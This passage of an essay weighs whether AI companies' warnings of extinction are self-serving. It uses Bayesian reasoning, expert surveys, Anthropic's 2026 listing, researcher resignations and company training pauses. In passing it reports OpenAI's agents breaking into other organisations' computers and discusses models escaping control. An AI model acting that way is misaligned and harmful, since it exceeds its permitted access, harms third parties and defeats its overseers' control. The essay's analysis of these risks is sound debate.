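Some people respond to the distraction claim by questioning whether anyone has to choose between present and future risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that the *Nature* editorial gave no good reason against caring about both. That is a fair answer to someone who dismisses future risks altogether, but it is less help to a legislator who has time for only one AI bill this year.

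A stronger reply is that both camps want binding rules, which most AI companies resist. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 Transformer article by a member of the safety camp, made this case. It pointed out that people in both camps had supported the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order. It also cited Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, which found that two-thirds of European legislators' meetings about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. On this view, the two camps are fighting over the small share of legislators' time that companies don't take.

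The camps' interests overlap on many of the measures that Casper and colleagues proposed, such as incident reports, independent assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection, for example, would let an employee safely report either a dangerous model or hidden research on harm to children. The camps' interests overlap much less on which AI systems a law should cover. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a small company's software would get no help from a rule that covers only the few most powerful models, and regulating hiring software would not stop a frontier model from escaping control.

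Some people who fear extinction also distrust what the companies say about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an AI safety group, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it to prevent disaster. Shoker thinks the companies are distracting people from present harms, while Kokotajlo thinks they are distracting people from effective action against future ones. Both could be right if executives describe the danger vividly and then offer voluntary measures. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

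### Who gains when present harms come first

A company can also use present harms to draw attention away from future ones. Clegg wanted politicians to focus on problems such as making AI-generated content easier to detect. Meta was publishing the weights of its most capable models at the time, and a law against catastrophic misuse could have stopped this. A rule on labelling AI-generated pictures would have cost it far less. Transformer doubted that Meta cared much about present harms and suspected it of encouraging the quarrel between the two camps so that neither would get the laws it wanted. Nobody has produced evidence of such a plan, but Meta did stand to gain from the priorities Clegg proposed.

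Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere sells language models to businesses, said in 2023 that spending all our time on whether superintelligent AI will wipe us out was "an absurd use" of that time. He may be right, but he also has a commercial interest in this view, because businesses are more likely to buy from an industry they don't associate with extinction.

Politicians can use present harms in the same way. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks, partly on the grounds that it ignored smaller models. People who worry about present harms make a similar point, but his veto spared the largest developers and did nothing to regulate smaller models.

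Warnings about jobs serve several interests. Unions gain members, and politicians gain a subject that voters understand. AI companies have more to lose from this fear, yet an executive who predicts that AI will replace office workers is also telling employers that his company's product can do the work. The company can respond with money for the people affected, as Anthropic has done with its $200 million commitment. This restricts its business much less than a limit on training would. News publishers have an interest in another present harm, the use of copyrighted work by AI companies. *The New York Times* reports on OpenAI while suing it for using the newspaper's articles.

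Companies also have reasons to address some present harms more than others. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven leading model families and found that developers regularly discuss bias, offensive content and false statements, but pay little attention to addiction or to users losing skills because they rely on AI. The leading AI conferences neglect these subjects too. Extinction can't be the main distraction here, since other present harms get plenty of attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, including that addiction is harder to detect than an offensive sentence. Another is commercial interest, since making fewer mistakes makes a chatbot easier to sell, while reducing addiction means getting people to use it less.

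## How far a speaker's interest should lower trust in a warning

Chief executives, chip makers, safety researchers and their critics all gain something when people accept their view of extinction risk, so a listener who ignored everyone with an interest would have hardly anyone left to ask.

### Why a motive can't refute a warning

A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to collapse will earn money if she hires him to repair it, but that doesn't mean the roof is safe. The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of its source. Someone commits it by concluding that AI is harmless because Anthropic profits from warnings, or that AI must be deadly because venture capitalists deny the danger.

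When a roofer warns a homeowner that her roof is unsound, his motive doesn't matter if she can climb up and inspect the beams. If she can't, she has to rely on his word and can reasonably ask how often he says the same thing about sound roofs. Most people are equally unable to check when a frontier developer describes a model that nobody outside the company can test. The developer's interest affects how far they should trust the description, but not what the model can do.

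In an essay on the warnings of September 2026, the former congressman Adam Kinzinger says he believes that AI could be dangerous but distrusts the rules that the executives want. He thus avoids the fallacy of rejecting a warning because the speaker gains from it. A roofer can likewise be right that a roof needs repair and still recommend the most expensive one. Kinzinger is less careful when he argues that rivals such as Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk would agree so quickly only if the deal suited them all, since they might also agree quickly if the danger were real. He has a small interest of his own, because he asks for paid subscriptions partway through the essay.

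### What an interested warning is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a rough idea of how far to discount a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. An executive who gains from alarm would warn of it with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not. The listener's new estimate after hearing the warning is

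(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or about 14%.

The table repeats the calculation for a speaker with nothing to gain and for one who loses money by speaking. It also shows what the listener should believe if the speaker stays silent. All the numbers are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
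|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Has no interest | 0.9 | 0.2 | 33% | 1% |
| Gives up money to speak | 0.3 | 0.03 | 53% | 7% |

People who would lose money by giving a warning seldom give one even when the danger is real, but they almost never do when it isn't, so a warning from one of them is strong evidence of danger. Their silence is only weak evidence of safety, because most of them would stay quiet to keep the money either way.

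A warning from an executive who stands to profit from it still slightly raises belief in the danger. It would lower belief only if the executive were more likely to give the warning when the danger was unreal than when it was real. That could in principle happen if companies with disappointing models exaggerated their power while companies with truly dangerous ones kept quiet. A profit motive alone doesn't establish this, so anyone who treats Anthropic's warnings as proof that AI is safe has to argue that something like it is happening.

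Several warnings from interested speakers are stronger evidence than one only if the speakers reached their views independently. If one executive's warning raises belief in a risk from 10% to about 14%, warnings from three executives who reached their views separately would raise it to about 27%. Belief should stay near 14% if the second and third were only repeating a message that had worked for the first.

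Nobody has measured these probabilities for real executives. Much of the dispute over the companies' motives is about the 0.6, the chance that they would give the warning anyway.

### Whether unaffiliated experts worry as much

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an October 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander rejects three versions of the claim that AI companies warn of extinction for their own gain. In these versions, they do it to advertise their products, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors. He calls all three "clearly false" because experts without company ties are just as concerned, the executives were worried before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander has a tie of his own, since he co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former AI company employees he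 cites.

His main evidence on experts is a survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they answered in December 2024, although the results came out only in September 2026. The organisers wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI outlets. About 10% replied, and the organisers then removed those they had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and 51% of respondents gave at least that.

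Alexander reports these results correctly, but they don't quite support "just as concerned". The question includes futures in which people survive but lose control, and its general version has no deadline. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction alone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher estimates, such as about 50%, without a time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Insiders who speak publicly therefore seem more worried than the typical researcher, though the most worried insiders are also the most likely to speak.

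The low response rate is a more common objection to the survey. People who fear AI may be more eager to answer questions about it, and this self-selection can change results a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023.

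AI Impacts, which runs the survey, answers this objection in its *FAQ*. It pays people to take part, and its invitation doesn't mention risk. In the 2023 round, people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. Industry and academic researchers both had medians of at least 5%. These are good answers for 2023, when 15% of those invited took part. By the next round the response rate had fallen and the median had doubled, so the checks need repeating before anyone treats the whole increase as a change in researchers' views.

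AI Impacts is less convincing when it says it has little reason to please funders because money for surveys like its own is easy to find. The money may be easy to find because donors who worry about extinction want the surveys done.

Other critics object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the survey in 2023 because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London instead asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI.

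| | Survey that Alexander cites | University College London survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | December 2024 | June–July 2024 |
| Invitations | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 1,580 (8% of invitations) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Main result | Median of 10% | 3% named existential risk |

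O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Deliberate misuse was the most common worry, at 11%, and another 4% named alignment and control, which many people would group with the fear of extinction.

The two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about fraud. Even in the survey Alexander cites, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In the same survey, 34% wanted faster development and 34% wanted slower.

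Alexander guesses that the estimates would be higher today. The newest survey can't confirm this, because only 103 researchers took part and they answered a different question. In October 2026, 30% of them thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

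Together these surveys are good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear of extinction, but poor evidence of how likely extinction is, because publishing machine learning papers doesn't make anyone good at forecasting.

### Beliefs that came before the companies

Alexander's second argument is stronger. Amodei took part in a long debate on superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Alexander says Musk had no business ventures in AI at that point. This is a little too generous, because Musk had already invested in DeepMind and another AI start-up, Vicarious, though he said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

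The idea of slowing down together is also older than Anthropic. In 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped companies would cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei was promoting something like pacing nine years before 2026, which counts against the claim that he invented it that year to sell shares.

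These records make it hard to believe that the founders are lying about what they fear, but they don't rule out that money has influenced them since. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That averages about $21 billion each. A person with that much at stake can go on believing in the danger and still be too easily persuaded that the world is safer if their company stays ahead. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports Kokotajlo's view that senior people at the leading developers see themselves as the good side and think stopping would make things worse.

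Investors may also have chosen founders with convenient beliefs. Imagine three equally able researchers. One thinks AI will remain a modest tool, one thinks it is too dangerous for anyone to build, and one thinks it will transform the world, so careful people should build it first. The third is the most likely to ask investors for billions and get them. All three are sincere, but only the third ends up running a frontier developer, and her sincerity is little evidence that she is right. Altman's 2015 essay fits this pattern. In it he asked for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and by the end of the year he had helped found a company of his own.

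This reply covers only people who run companies. It can't explain why Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of deep learning, came to fear the technology he helped create, or why Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Alexander could fairly say that the critics need a separate explanation for each of them.

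On the third argument, warnings can indeed hurt the companies that issue them. Customers may avoid a product that its maker calls dangerous, and governments may restrict it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. An executive's warnings would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. Kinzinger thinks years of frightening predictions also helped turn the public against data centres.

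But companies sometimes do foolish things, and they can benefit from warnings without having planned to. An executive may say what he believes, notice that investors and legislators listen more closely when he does, and say it more often. Alexander's argument counts strongly against a secret plan but much less against this kind of habit.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics say that frightening warnings about AI also serve as advertising, because a model powerful enough to kill everyone must also be good at office work. The charge became more pointed in September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors. He also thought companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller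 rivals.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, almost ten weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Reports of the company's value differ because they use different prices and count different shares. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares it might still issue, mostly to staff, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Many headlines gave $2 trillion, which is the wider count at the opening price of $111.50. The shares closed at $97.17, or $1.8 trillion by the same count, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

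Anthropic had a reason to want a high offer price. It sold about 956 million new shares, so each extra dollar per share brought it nearly $1 billion. The founders had less to gain from brief excitement, because they can't sell their shares for up to a year. Other employees could sell up to 10% of theirs on the first day.

There is no evidence that the warnings raised the price. Investors' estimates of a fair valuation fell in the weeks before the listing, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November. The Paypers links the fall to a company briefing on its finances and a drop in technology shares. The shares then sold for more than those estimates suggested, but investors had an ordinary reason to want them, since Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year had grown from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion.

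The charge that warnings are advertising fits some parts of them better than others. Saying that models are extremely capable helps to sell them, but saying that they may escape control describes a defect, since no company wants to buy software that might disobey it. A promise to slow down is even harder to explain as advertising, since Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and needs rapid growth to pay for them.

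Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. American law requires companies selling shares to disclose serious risks, and shareholders have a harder time suing over a risk the company disclosed. A careful lawyer would include the warning whether or not the executives believed it, so readers can learn almost nothing about the danger from it.

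On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Keeping the promise will require large sacrifices that making it did not, so his later conduct will be much better evidence of his commitment than his words.

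Some statements by Anthropic's staff are hard to read as advertising. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet and publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned in protest.

### People who gave something up to speak

The colleague was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes a passage in which he wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives express more fear in private than in public. If he is right, the executives' interests on balance lead them to understate the danger, and their public warnings deserve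 more weight than they get in the 14% example.

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, which they own only after working for a set time. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. That comes close to the costly warning in the table, but Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, and his post drew over 115 million views, which may help his career. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was mainly warning about what competition would lead companies to do, which outsiders can judge about as well as he can.

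Coxon's sacrifice is strong evidence that he means what he says, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose the leading developers employ 3,000 researchers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year even if the danger is unreal. The chance that at least one does so is 95%. The 53% in the table would apply to a person chosen in advance, but Coxon became known because he resigned. The proportion of researchers who leave in protest would be more informative than any single case. Alexander mentions dozens of others, but nobody seems to have compared their number with the number who left for ordinary reasons or stayed.

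OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused in 2024, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI dropped the clause after the press reported it and told former employees that they would keep their shares, so he probably lost nothing. But he couldn't have known that when he refused, and his refusal is informative because he expected it to cost him money.

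If a non-disparagement clause forces former employees to give up their shares to criticise the company, silence from most of them is no reassurance. Such clauses suppress criticism but not praise, so the public hears a selection of views that favours the company.

Kokotajlo gave up less to make his later warnings. He now leads an AI safety organisation, which would lose its purpose if people stopped worrying about AI. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. He also told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that he had advised Coxon before the resignation, so their warnings are less independent than two separate departures would suggest.

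### What a company's pause is worth

Companies can also back a warning at their own expense by delaying products. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, and Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in November. A delay costs a company more than publishing an essay, and a company interested only in sales would avoid it.

But a company might pause for reasons unrelated to extinction. OpenAI's agents had been breaking into other organisations' computers, and any software company might halt a product that did that, if only to avoid lawsuits. A pause after an incident is fairly good evidence of a present security problem and weaker evidence that executives expect a catastrophe. A long pause without an incident, while competitors kept going, would be far stronger evidence that they do.

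No frontier developer has done that. Yeni Akit reports Irving's argument that companies describe the race as a coordination problem although each of them could stop on its own. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models while they called for a slowdown. They may not believe their own warnings, as a cynic would conclude, or they may believe that a less careful company would take their place. The behaviour fits both explanations, so it can't show which is true.

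### People who call the risk overblown

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and an investor in AI companies would call it overblown with probability 0.9 if it were not real and 0.6 if it were. Hearing the investor say so should lower the listener's estimate to about 7%. The same statement from an expert with no stake, who would make it with probability 0.9 if the danger were not real and 0.2 if it were, should lower the estimate to about 2%.

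David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blames alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" meant to help China. Both remarks are about who is behind the warnings, so even if they were accurate, they wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous. Each man also has an interest, since Sacks's investment firm would gain from light regulation and Trump benefits politically from the growth that AI spending has produced.

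Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed with Trump in September that there had been too much alarm, and said companies could pace themselves. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. But Nvidia also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing, so if warnings raised Anthropic's value, Nvidia would profit from them too.

Alexander's questions are a fair test for these speakers too. Some people without an obvious stake share their doubts. Dietterich is one, and nearly half the researchers in the survey Alexander cites put the chance of catastrophe below 10%. Some speakers also held their view before they profited from it. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, now runs an AI company that Alexander notes is worth $3 billion, but he dismissed fears of extinction long before he founded it. Alexander defends Amodei because his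 beliefs came before his company, and the same defence applies to LeCun.

Speakers act against their own interest much less often when they reassure than when they warn. A safety researcher who closed her own group because she had decided the danger was small would be an example of the former. But people who think a risk is negligible seldom give up a job to say so, whether or not they are right, so the rarity of such cases is only slight evidence that the danger is real.
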